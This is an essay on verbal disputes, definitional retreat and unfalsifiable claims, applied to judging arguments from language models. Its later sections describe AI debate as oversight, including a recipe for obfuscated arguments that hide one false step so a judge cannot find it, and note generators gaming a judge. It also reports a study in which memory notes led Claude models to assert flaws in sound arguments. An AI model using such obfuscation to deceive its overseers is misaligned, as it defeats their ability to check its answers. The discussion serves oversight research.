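People also argue about how they should use a word. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) calls such an argument a metalinguistic negotiation if the speakers use the word rather than talk about it. In one of the paper's examples, two cooks agree about how a chilli tastes, but one says it is spicy and the other says it isn't. They have a reason to argue, because cooks who agree to call a dish spicy usually stop adding spice. Another example is a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's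 greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast the horse was, but they probably disagreed about whether horses deserve that sort of praise.

"The witness didn't lie" can be a move in such a negotiation. If a school expels pupils for lying, its teachers have good reason to argue about what "lying" should cover. A defender may propose that we use the word only for attempts to deceive, perhaps because those do the most harm. The defender then has to justify the proposal by its benefits, and cannot present it as a discovery about liars.

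In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast agrees that some disputes about values are of this kind, but he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they start from the social role a word already has. He distinguishes a core meaning, which speakers share mainly because they need to coordinate, from a further meaning that they can keep disputing. On a view like this, judges and lawyers could agree on the meaning of "lie" well enough to run a court and still disagree about what lying really is.

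### Chalmers's method of elimination

William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about the meaning of "go round".

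In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In one of his examples, two people agree that Sue said something false without believing it was false, and they agree on how far she was to blame. One says she lied, because he thinks any false statement is a lie. The other disagrees only about whether to call it lying, since the two agree about everything important in the case.

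It is often hard to tell whether a dispute is verbal by asking for definitions, because people use many words competently without being able to define them. Chalmers therefore proposes a method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word. It saves time to ban its obvious synonyms too.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose disagreement is part of the original one. As a rough check, reasonable parties who came to agree that the new sentence was true would also accept the old one, and if they agreed it was false they would reject the old one.
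3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by, and the parties can argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, unless the language has run out of words for what divides them.

A disagreement doesn't count if it matters only because resolving it would settle the meaning of the banned word. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Resolving the second disagreement might end the argument about Pluto, but only because they would then agree on how to use "planet".

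Chalmers adds the "subscript gambit" for disputes about what something is. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they should call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. They can then ask whether they disagree about either, for example about which one moral responsibility requires.

In the case of the frightened witness, let "lie-1" mean asserting what one believes false in order to deceive, and "lie-2" mean asserting what one believes false for any reason. The defender and the critic can agree that the witness told a lie-2 but not a lie-1. If they still disagree about whether he wronged the court, or whether he deserves the same punishment as a witness who fools the jury, that is what they were really arguing about. If they agree about everything else, their dispute is only about the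 word "lie".

The defender might still ask which of the two is *really* lying. Chalmers accepts that linguists and psychologists can investigate which one people mean by "lying". But once we know that, and everything else about lie-1 and lie-2, he thinks the remaining question has no importance of its own and that caring about it would be fetishistic. He recommends asking what we want a concept to do and then looking for whatever does it. We might want a concept of lying to explain why people can rely on testimony, and also to decide whom to punish, but the same concept may not be best for both.

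Chalmers presents the method as an aid to judgment rather than a mechanical test. A remaining disagreement shows that the dispute was not just about words, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. Since "we're just using the word differently" is a convenient way to dismiss an objection, the judge should let the critic look for a remaining disagreement before accepting that reply.

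### Other accounts of verbal disputes

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal seems to matter a great deal, because the right response would be to declare the dispute over. Philosophers agree on the easy cases. Viktoria Knoll gives the example of people who seem to disagree only because they use "billion" differently, as can happen when one means a thousand million and the other a million million. Accounts of verbal disputes differ over what such cases have in common.

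Carrie Jenkins proposed in 2014 that a sincere dispute is merely verbal if the parties do not disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to because they use some piece of language differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, builds on her account but objects that it gives no principled way to identify the subject matter. In his example, one person in a pub says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and another corrects this to 69.8%. The first means the 2016 primary in Alaska and the second means the one in Hawaii, and both figures are right. We can call this dispute merely verbal only because we know which election each speaker had in mind. Miller's own account appeals to common ground, the propositions that both speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation. In the pub, each speaker states something the other accepts, but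 neither realises it.

Brendan Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, treats a merely verbal dispute as a defect in a conversation that arises when the parties differ about which question they are immediately trying to answer. He argues that this defect doesn't show that either question is empty. If philosophers who argue about whether the mind is the brain turn out to be answering subtly different questions, both questions may still be worth answering.

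Balcerak Jackson's account seems the most useful for judging arguments from a language model. Jenkins's definition applies to sincere disputes, and Chalmers's own definition appeals to what the parties believe about meanings, but it may be unclear whether a model is sincere or has beliefs. A judge can still write down the question an objection raises and the question the reply answers. The critic who brings up the witness asks whether everyone who asserts something they believe is false intends to deceive. The reply that the witness isn't really lying answers a question about what to call a lie, which may be a good one, but it leaves the critic's question unanswered.

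### A test for definitional retreat

Chalmers designed his method for two people, but he notes that it can also clarify what one person is claiming. A judge can therefore apply it to the same defender before and after an objection:

1. Restate the original claim without the disputed word, going by how the defender used the word before the objection.
2. Restate the claim after the reply in the same way.
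3. Compare the cases that each version rules out.
4. Restate the conclusions that the defender draws from the claim, and check whether the new version still supports them.

The essay on the frightened witness concludes that he hasn't lied and doesn't deserve a liar's punishment. Suppose it never defines "lie", but early on calls several people liars only because they asserted what they believed to be false. The table compares the original claim with what remains of it after two possible replies. The sentence "whoever lies intends to deceive" is the same in every version.

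| What the defender means by a lie | The claim without the word "lie" | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Originally: asserting what one believes false | Whoever asserts what they believe false intends to deceive. | Anyone who does so without intending to deceive |
| "A lie needs an intention to deceive." | Whoever asserts what they believe false, intending to deceive, intends to deceive. | Nothing |
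| "A lie needs some chance of being believed." | Whoever asserts what they believe false, thinking that someone may believe it, intends to deceive. | Anyone who thinks that someone may believe it but doesn't intend to deceive |

The reply that requires an intention to deceive removes all the content from the claim. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, the pupil Delta's redefinitions of "polyhedron" were leading toward the same result.

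The reply that requires a chance of being believed excludes the witness, who knows that nobody will believe him, but the narrower claim can still be refuted. Suppose a hostage reads out a statement that his captors are treating him well. He thinks some viewers may believe it, and he hopes they won't. If he is asserting what he reads, he is a counterexample to the new version. The judge can therefore treat the reply as a weaker claim and ask the usual questions about it.

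Restated without the word "liar", the essay's conclusion is that a person who asserts in court what he believes false, without intending to deceive, doesn't deserve the punishment we give to people who do intend to deceive. This may be true, but it needs an argument about what courts punish people for, and a definition can't provide one. The missing argument is easy to overlook when the essay uses "liar", because calling someone a liar already blames him. Plunkett and Sundell mention a 1938 paper in which the philosopher Charles Stevenson called this kind of move "persuasive definition". The speaker changes what a word describes, while the word keeps its power to praise or condemn.

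### Hard cases for the test

Some claims are about a word itself, and banning the word would remove their subject. A dictionary editor who says that English speakers use "lie" only for attempts to deceive is making a claim that a survey could refute. The judge should leave the word in and ask what evidence about usage would count against the claim. If the editor is right, "whoever lies intends to deceive" is true by definition, and a defender who always meant it that way hasn't retreated. But then the sentence was never evidence about whom to punish. The judge should watch for a defender who treats it as a fact about English when critics attack it and as a fact about liars when drawing conclusions.

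Basic moral words cause a different problem. Two people may agree about everything that would happen if someone lied to save a friend from a murderer, and still disagree about whether he ought to lie. If they ban "ought", they will use "right" or "should" instead, and once they have banned all the moral words they may be unable to say what they disagree about. Chalmers thinks they have then reached a bedrock concept, which is too basic for anyone to clarify the dispute in simpler terms, so he doesn't conclude that the dispute is verbal. He suggests that "conscious" and "exist" may also express such concepts.

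This exception gives a defender another way to avoid objections, since anyone can claim that a disputed word is bedrock. Chalmers replies that the exception is rare. If two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle but disagree about whether it is a car, for example, their dispute is plainly verbal. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against the view that concepts form a web in which none is more basic than the rest. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, two people in a moral dispute can mean different things by "good" and still really disagree, because each is recommending a way of using the word. They consider this a strong candidate for explaining evaluative language generally, but don't claim to have proved it for any particular kind of evaluative language.

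A judge can often tell whether a claim has changed, without having to define its terms, by checking whether the advice that goes with it has changed. Suppose a defender says that one ought never to lie, and a critic raises the case of a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. The defender answers that "one ought never to lie" means only that there is always some reason not to. If the defender used to advise telling the murderer the truth and now advises lying to him, the claim has changed.

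Many disputes are partly about words and partly about facts. The defender may use "lie" to mean lie-1 while the critic uses it to mean lie-2. They may also disagree about a fact, with the defender thinking that the witness hopes to fool an appeal judge and the critic thinking that he doesn't. Pointing out that they use "lie" differently is correct, but it answers only part of the objection. The defender still has to answer the question about the appeal judge.

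The most serious weakness is that a generator can shift the meaning of the replacement words. The defender accepts the restatement "whoever asserts what they believe false intends to deceive", then says the witness didn't really *assert* anything. If the judge also bans "assert" and substitutes "says in earnest", the defender can dispute "in earnest". Chalmers expects people to repeat the method when a new word causes trouble, and this may work for two people who want to understand each other. It works less well when replies are selected for surviving objections, because each repetition uses up the judge's time, and selection may favour replies that shift whichever words the judge hasn't yet banned.

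Comparing verdicts on cases is therefore safer than comparing definitions. The judge describes what several people said, believed and wanted, without using words like "lie" or "assert", and the defender has to say which of them would refute the claim. Under the original claim, the witness would, and so would the hostage and the spokesman who denies the invasion on television. If the defender later says that only the hostage would, the defender has narrowed the claim, and the judge doesn't need to find out which word changed meaning. The judge should keep adding new cases, since a defender can give the same verdicts on familiar cases while changing what the claim means for others.

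### Detecting changes of meaning automatically

A process that produces thousands of arguments would need a language model to do much of this checking. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, tested seven models of the time on naming the fallacy in a short text. They scored each model by macro-F1, where a perfect score is 100. This measure combines how often the model was right when it named a type of fallacy with the share of that type's examples it found, then averages the results across types.

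GPT-4 did best overall, but its scores varied greatly with the material. Its best score was about 80 on short answers to questions, where it chose among five types of fallacy, and 51 on examples from educational websites, where it chose among 13. On news and posts about Covid-19, its best score was 25. A much smaller model trained specifically for the task scored 65 on the educational examples.

These scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced GPT-4. Even in 2024, they didn't measure how well a model detected equivocation in particular, because they were averaged over many fallacies. A judge also has to compare what a word meant on page two with what it means after the fourth objection, which naming the fallacy in a short passage doesn't require. Shen and colleagues tested yet another skill, resisting a fallacy.

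Pan and colleagues also tested whether models did better if they analysed the text in stages before naming the fallacy. Smaller models often gained a lot. On a collection with 23 types of fallacy, Llama 3 8B rose from 25 to 34, while GPT-4 rose only from 49 to 53. These figures probably overstate the benefit of staged prompts, because they compare the best of five staged prompts with the better of two simple ones. One staged prompt had the model pick out the premises and the conclusion and then check whether the conclusion followed. This sounds like what a careful reader would do, but the prompt ranked last of all seven on average. So making a model follow the steps of Chalmers's method may not help it find changes of meaning. A suitable trial would use pairs of arguments from before and after an objection, some with a changed meaning and some with an honest clarification, and count the mistakes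 on both kinds.

Both kinds of mistake matter because honest clarifications may be much more common than shifts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies change the meaning of a word, and a detector flags 80% of those but also 10% of the replies that don't. It will flag 40 real shifts and 95 other replies, so only about 30% of its warnings will be correct. The developer would therefore do better to respond to a warning by asking the defender for verdicts on cases than by rejecting the reply.

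## Formulations that nothing could refute

Asking a defender which cases would refute a claim helps only if such cases exist. If none do, critics usually call the claim unfalsifiable, but people use that word for several different things, and not all of them are faults.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why no observation refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | Whoever lies in order to deceive intends to deceive. | It is true whatever liars are like. |
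| Too vague to test | Lying is bound up with deception. | Nobody can tell what it implies about a particular liar. |
| Built-in excuse | Whoever lies intends to deceive, and those who seem not to are hiding the intention, even from themselves. | A defender can treat every apparent counterexample as a well-hidden intention. |
| Open only to argument | Lying is wrong because it abuses another person's trust. | People can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about what made it wrong. |

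The tautology rules out nothing, which is harmless until somebody draws a conclusion from it about the frightened witness. The vague claim may rule something out, but a critic has to ask what it implies about the witness before attacking it.

The claim with the built-in excuse, like the claim about Flew's invisible gardener, keeps its content but is no longer exposed to objections. Nobody can show that a liar lacks the intention without first rejecting the excuse.

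The claim about trust can still be challenged, but by arguments and judgments about cases. The witness is a problem for it because nobody in court trusts him, yet what he does still seems wrong.

To show how easily the theories of Freud and Adler could explain anything, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both felt inferior, so one had to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper allowed that such theories might still be true, since a pseudoscience may stumble on the truth. Similarly, a claim that a liar has a certain intention may be true even if nobody can detect the intention.

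### Excuses added later and excuses built in

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, draws on a paper he wrote with the philosopher Johan Braeckman to distinguish two sources of this protection. An "immunizing strategy", in their narrow sense, is an argument that defenders bring in from outside a belief system to shield it. An "epistemic defence mechanism" has the same effect but is part of the belief system. Astrologers who word their forecasts loosely are using a strategy, because nothing in astrology requires loose wording. Freud's theory has a defence mechanism, because it implies that people will resist it. On his account, critics have repressed wishes of their own, and their objections are this resistance in disguise.

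Boudry and Braeckman describe five types of protection, which can take either form:

- Equivocation and moving targets. When Christ did not return in 1873–74 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses said that he had returned as an invisible spirit.
- Causes that people infer only afterwards. A water diviner told the magician James Randi that he didn't count his failures, because his powers obviously weren't working at those times.
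- Conspiracy thinking. The historian David Jacobs believes that aliens abduct people. He explains the weak evidence by saying that the aliens implant false memories and alter what witnesses perceive.
- Changing the rules of the debate. Some advocates of alternative medicine say that every patient is unique, so there is no point in comparing groups of patients in a trial.
- Invisible escape clauses. In 1857 Philip Gosse proposed that God had created a young Earth complete with the geological signs of an old one.

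It is often hard to tell a strategy from a defence mechanism. Parapsychologists, for example, explain failed experiments by saying that psychic powers are elusive. This is a defence mechanism if elusiveness is part of their theory and a strategy if it is an excuse from outside, but nobody has the authority to decide what the theory includes. An excuse can also start outside a belief system and gradually become part of it. Boudry and Braeckman accept both points.

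When a process selects arguments for surviving objections, it still matters whether an excuse was added in reply to an objection or was part of the claim from the start. A judge who compares the claim before and after an objection can catch an added excuse, but not one that was in the first draft, because the claim never changes. A generator that opens with "those who seem not to intend it are hiding the intention" does not need to change its claim when someone objects, so selection may favour such drafts. The judge therefore has to examine the original claim as well as the changes.

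Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, cite Stephen Toulmin's remark that severe criticism increases the selective pressure on ideas. They add that an evolutionary account is neutral about which pressures are at work. They think science progresses because its institutions strengthen the pressure from evidence and suppress other pressures. A developer who makes a critic harsher without improving how well it detects excuses built into arguments may only select for arguments with better excuses.

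### When it is reasonable to resist evidence

Philosophers have argued about built-in excuses mostly when discussing conspiracy theories. Critics call these theories "self-sealing", because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. In 1999 Brian Keeley pointed out that this is sometimes reasonable, since real conspirators do try to mislead investigators. He thought a strict demand for falsifiability would have led people to drop their suspicions about Watergate and Iran-Contra too early, and perhaps never to uncover either scandal.

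In 2021 M. Giulia Napolitano proposed making self-sealing part of the definition of a conspiracy theory. On her account, a belief in a conspiracy qualifies only if the believer would dismiss any counter-evidence as the conspirators' work. "Particularists", who think that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own evidence, reply that critics switch between different senses of "self-sealing". Scientists also resist some contrary evidence, and a determined defender can save any theory, as the Duhem–Quine thesis implies. The real fault is letting nothing count against a theory in practice, and particularists doubt that most believers do this.

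In a 2024 experiment, short conversations with an AI system that used evidence tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect lasted, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. This shows that many believers respond to evidence, though an average can't rule out that some never do.

A calculation shows how much resistance is reasonable. Suppose that a historian is 30% confident that there was a plot, and then a witness contradicts it. If there was no plot, the witness was certain to say so. If there was one, the witness would say so only if the plotters had corrupted them, which she thinks was 90% likely. Her confidence should then be

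(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28.

She is right to be almost unmoved. But if five independent witnesses contradict the plot, and she thinks the plotters had only an even chance of corrupting each one, her confidence should fall to about 1%. She would also be wrong to treat the contradictions as support. If a confession would raise her confidence in the plot, the lack of one has to lower it, at least slightly.

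Boudry argued in 2023 that a conspiracy theory is unfounded once its defenders can save it only by supposing that the conspirators are preternaturally clever and powerful. He thought almost all popular conspiracy theories are unfounded by this standard. Particularists answer that many secret schemes that turned out to be real, including MK-Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, didn't require such conspirators. Both sides could accept the historian's calculation without resolving their disagreement, which is about how often a cover-up on the necessary scale is plausible.

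The same reasoning applies to hidden intentions. People sometimes conceal their motives from themselves, so a defender may reasonably suggest that the frightened witness did. The suggestion would be stronger if the witness later kept asking friends whether any of the jurors had believed him. But a defender who needs a hidden intention for every liar who seems to be a counterexample, and has no separate evidence for any of these intentions, should become much less confident in the claim.

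### Popper's standard for philosophy

Many philosophical claims can be tested only by argument. Popper discussed them in "On the Status of Science and of Metaphysics", a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*. His examples included determinism, the view that the present already fixes the future in every detail, and idealism, the view that the world is only my dream. He thought both were false but that no observation could refute them. He also warned against inferring that a theory is true because nobody can refute it, since determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable but can't both be true.

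Popper's answer was to treat a philosophical theory as an attempt to solve a problem. Critics can then ask whether it solves the problem, whether it does so better than its rivals, and whether it has merely shifted the problem. They can also ask whether it is simple and fruitful, and whether it conflicts with theories we need to solve other problems. *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and its Problems* (2014) stresses that no solution is final on this view, so critics can only discuss whether a theory solves its problem for the time being.

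Suppose we want to explain why lying is wrong. One theory is that lying abuses trust, and a rival is that it gives people false beliefs. The frightened witness who lies is a problem for both, since nobody trusts or believes him. A third theory, that a liar breaks an implied promise to be truthful, handles this case better because the witness has sworn to tell the truth. But critics can object that we then need to explain why it is wrong to break a promise that nobody relied on. These objections give us reasons to prefer one theory to another, even though no observation has refuted any of them.

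### Whether a generator could exploit the standard

Popper's standard works well against tautologies and vague claims. They may survive every objection, but they solve no problem, so they should lose to any rival that solves one.

Asking only which theory explains more works less well against built-in excuses, because a judge would then favour theories like Freud's and Adler's. Boudry discusses a similar trap in arguments for creationism, where someone can explain every fact about living things by saying that God wanted it that way. This adds a new divine wish for each fact while looking like a single explanation, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher called "spurious unification". A theory that assigns a new hidden intention to each liar who doesn't seem to fit it has the same defect.

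Boudry thinks evidence could bear on the idea of a designer. He imagines biologists discovering that beetles all over the world have Biblical messages in tiny Hebrew letters on their shields. One simple assumption about what the designer wanted would then explain many facts that evolution couldn't. He objects that the actual design argument yields nothing beyond the facts it was meant to explain.

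A judge of the argument can test for this defect by hiding the outcome of a case. Suppose two witnesses lie in court and then learn that nobody believed them. One is disappointed and the other doesn't care. The judge describes everything except their reactions and asks the defender what to expect. "Whoever lies intends to deceive" suggests that both should be disappointed, since each failed at something he was trying to do. The version that allows for hidden intentions fits either reaction, because a defender can always say that the indifferent witness is hiding his disappointment. It should therefore get no credit for explaining either reaction.

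A generator can also exploit the standard by choosing the problem. If it sets the problem as "How is lying connected with deception?", then "lying is bound up with deception" begins to look like an answer. It can also compare its theory with a foolish rival. Somebody else should therefore state the problem and choose the rivals.

The questions about simplicity and fruitfulness are harder to protect from gaming. Judges differ about what is simple, and a generator trained against one judge can learn that judge's taste. A theory may take years to prove fruitful, so a judge who has to decide immediately can only reward it for seeming promising. Popper's standard is still better than counting failed refutations, but it would need outside checks to withstand much optimization by the generator.

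### How people respond when facts threaten a belief

People can also be drawn to untestable claims when no process is selecting their arguments. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) reported four experiments on this in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*. Two found that being unable to test part of a belief allowed religious people to hold their beliefs with more conviction, and political partisans to take more extreme positions and criticise their opponents more harshly.

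The other two experiments examined what people do when facts threaten their views. Religious participants gave less testable reasons for their beliefs. Political partisans became more inclined to treat an issue as "moral opinion" and less as "a matter of facts".

Campbell and Friesen (2015), in *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, give an example of such a conversation. Somebody says a scientific study showed that vaccines cause autism. The other person replies that the researcher lost his medical licence and that later research found no link. The first answers that parents still have a right to decide for their children. This answer leaves the claim about autism undefended, and an honest speaker would withdraw that claim. Parents may well have the right to decide, but whether they do is a question for argument, not for medical research.

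Political issues often do involve moral opinions, so saying so isn't evasive in itself. But people in the experiment said so more readily when the facts were against them, which is suspicious. A judge can guard against this by asking defenders, before they see the evidence, whether it would matter.

According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, the researchers speculated that many beliefs lose their evidential part over time and become harder to challenge. They thought this could be valuable for beliefs such as "genocide is wrong", which people would find distressing to compromise. The experiments tested how people reacted to particular threats, not how beliefs change over the years, so they don't show such a drift. The participants were also defending beliefs they cared about. A language model may have no such attachment, but if a developer rewards it for surviving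 objections, that reward gives it a different incentive to drop whatever critics can test.

### When the charge is unfounded

Critics can misuse the word "unfalsifiable" too. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how notes that a model keeps between conversations affect its later judgments. In one experiment, users described setbacks caused by lenient feedback. For example, a student's grades had collapsed after a period when nobody marked down vague or unjustified steps. Five Claude models wrote notes on such conversations and later commented on 40 sound arguments in new sessions.

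Without notes, the models asserted a flaw in at most 4% of cases. With notes, four of the five did so in 46% to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five, judged whether each comment asserted a flaw, so its mistakes could affect the exact figures, but the increase is very large.

In one example, a business argument proposed serving both existing and new customers. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 called the evidence vague but praised the argument for rejecting a false choice. With a note, it called that same move a straw man and described the proposal as "vague to the point of being unfalsifiable". The proposal was vague, but sales figures could have shown that it had failed. Liang and colleagues counted every kind of asserted flaw, so their results don't show how often models call an argument unfalsifiable.

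A critic rewarded for finding faults will be tempted to call claims unfalsifiable, because that charge doesn't require a counterexample. A judge should therefore make the critic say what is wrong and demonstrate it. For a vague claim, the critic can describe one case and show that the wording allows opposite verdicts on it. For a claim with a built-in excuse, the critic can quote the excuse and describe a failure it would explain away. If a claim can be challenged only by argument, calling it unfalsifiable is no objection, and the critic has to argue against it. A defender can answer the charge by naming a case that would count against the claim, provided people could recognise such a case if they came across one.

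## Arguments too complex to rebut

A defender can keep a claim at full strength, say which cases would refute it, and still escape criticism by making the argument for it too hard to check. A critic of the theory of seven grades of intention, for example, has to work through forty pages to find out whether the frightened witness has an intention of the fifth grade.

Critics can fail because there are too many arguments, because one argument is too long, or because its flaw takes a lot of work to find. People call a flood of bad arguments a Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish, who was known for it in public debates. If a bad argument takes half a minute to state and five minutes to answer, a critic needs an hour and forty minutes to answer ten minutes of them. But each argument is easy to refute on its own, so a judge can make the speaker choose the best three and then disregard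 the rest.

This remedy doesn't work for a single long argument that depends on every step. If there are 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Checking a random sample doesn't help much either, unless many steps are wrong. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, a critic who checks ten at random will find it only 10% of the time. If ten are wrong, the critic will find at least one of them about 67% of the time.

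Even a short argument can have a flaw that takes a lot of work to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof, only a few pages long, that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later. They had time to read every step, but reading the faulty one wasn't enough to see that it failed.

Checking an argument one step at a time can help when people agree on what the steps are. *Theoria* (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to check 95 machine-written proofs with deliberate errors, in fields from mathematics to economics. Judging each proof as a whole caught 79 of the errors, while judging each step separately caught 90. Most of the gain came from hidden premises, where the number caught rose from 20 to 29 out of 32. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. Every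 proof in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often step-by-step checking would reject a sound proof.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Researchers hoped that debate would let people judge an argument without checking every step. In a recursive debate, one debater divides an argument into parts and the opponent picks the part that seems to contain a mistake. The first debater then divides that part, and they continue until the part is small enough for a person to judge. If each part splits in two, twenty rounds are enough to reach any one of about a million steps. But the opponent has to pick correctly every time, and an opponent who guesses will find a single mistake in only about one of a million debates.

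In 2020 the OpenAI team that had run the physics debates reported that cross-examination had made it harder for dishonest debaters to win by shifting the meaning of words. But they could still defend wrong answers with arguments that contained a fatal mistake neither side could locate. The team called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors smaller than itself because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. They support this with a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of these two steps is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which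 one to attack without being able to factorise the number.

The honest debater can say only that some step must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. A judge who checks a few steps learns little, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is nearly every step of a long dishonest one.

The team didn't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factorising is much harder than checking the proof. The honest debater could point to nothing similar in the team's physics arguments. As far as the team could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they were studying. There seemed to be no easy way to find the mistake without going through the whole argument.

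They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The arguer chooses another statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. The arguer then chooses a new statement B, also as likely to be true as false, and defends "A" with two more assertions, "if B, then A" and "if the first assertion is true, then A". If A is true, both are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. The arguer defends "if A, then F" in the same way, and then each new assertion. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

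This evidence comes from a small team's own debates, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. The recipe may also be harder to use in ordinary language, where "if A, then F" often sounds suspicious unless A is related to F.

### How much computing power the debaters have

If debaters have unlimited computing power, the honest one always knows which part to attack. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that such debaters can help a judge with limited time settle any question in the class NEXP, if they play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. Proofs in this class can be exponentially longer than the question. A question with 100 symbols might need a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too many for anyone to write down.

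Real debaters have limited computing power. The OpenAI team concluded that a judge could therefore trust only answers to questions in a class called MA, which complexity theorists believe is far smaller than the class that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle. For questions in MA, a debater can write out a complete proof of manageable length, and the judge can check it using some random choices.

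*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a debate in which one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. This saves the judge's time, but the first debater still has to write every step in a form that a person can check. That may be impossible if a model reached its answer through patterns it learned from enormous amounts of data.

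The post also explores a way to expose debaters who claim to know more than they do. In the prime number example, the honest debater could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the opponent whether the result has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, the honest debater can produce the factor. But this works only if the honest debater can make up a similar problem with a known solution, and the post gives examples where that is too hard. A reader replied that obfuscated arguments may also be hard to construct, because the chance of error has to be spread over many steps. This is easy with prime factors but may not be in most subjects.

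### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave a plain account of the idea. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. One model, the prover, argues for an answer, while another, the estimator, gives probabilities:

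1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The closer this probability is to the prover's answer, the more the prover can expect to score.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims that are supposed to settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims and for their combinations. It can therefore treat each subclaim as probably true while ruling out that all of them are true.
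4. The scoring compares the earlier estimate with what the new probabilities imply about the claim. The prover gains points in proportion to the difference if it named the right direction, and loses them if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When they reach a claim that a person can judge directly, the prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimate is from the person's verdict.

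The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count for more.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number is prime. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor, when one does. The estimator can give each range a 90% chance of being empty while still denying that all ten are empty. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can only pick a range at random and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range is empty and the prover gains 0.1 points. The other time it loses 0.9 points, so on average it gains nothing.

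The estimator can object that some step must be wrong without saying which. But a dishonest estimator can raise the same objection against a sound argument. If a claim depends on ten subclaims that are all true, the estimator can assign each a 90% probability and still maintain that one is false. The estimator is then completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so an honest prover has little to gain by challenging any one of them.

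For this reason, the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. Such an argument could be certain to fail even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, because there could always be exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 100.

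By contrast, suppose the claim is that most studies show a drug to be effective, and 40 out of 60 do. Critics would have to overturn ten of those 40 to remove the majority. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority disappears is at most 4%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect a positive score against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer all the subclaims correctly. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average gains from wrong answers close to zero. This holds even for unstable arguments, as long as the prover uses only a few subclaims at a time. Instability can therefore deprive honest provers of their reward without helping dishonest provers win.

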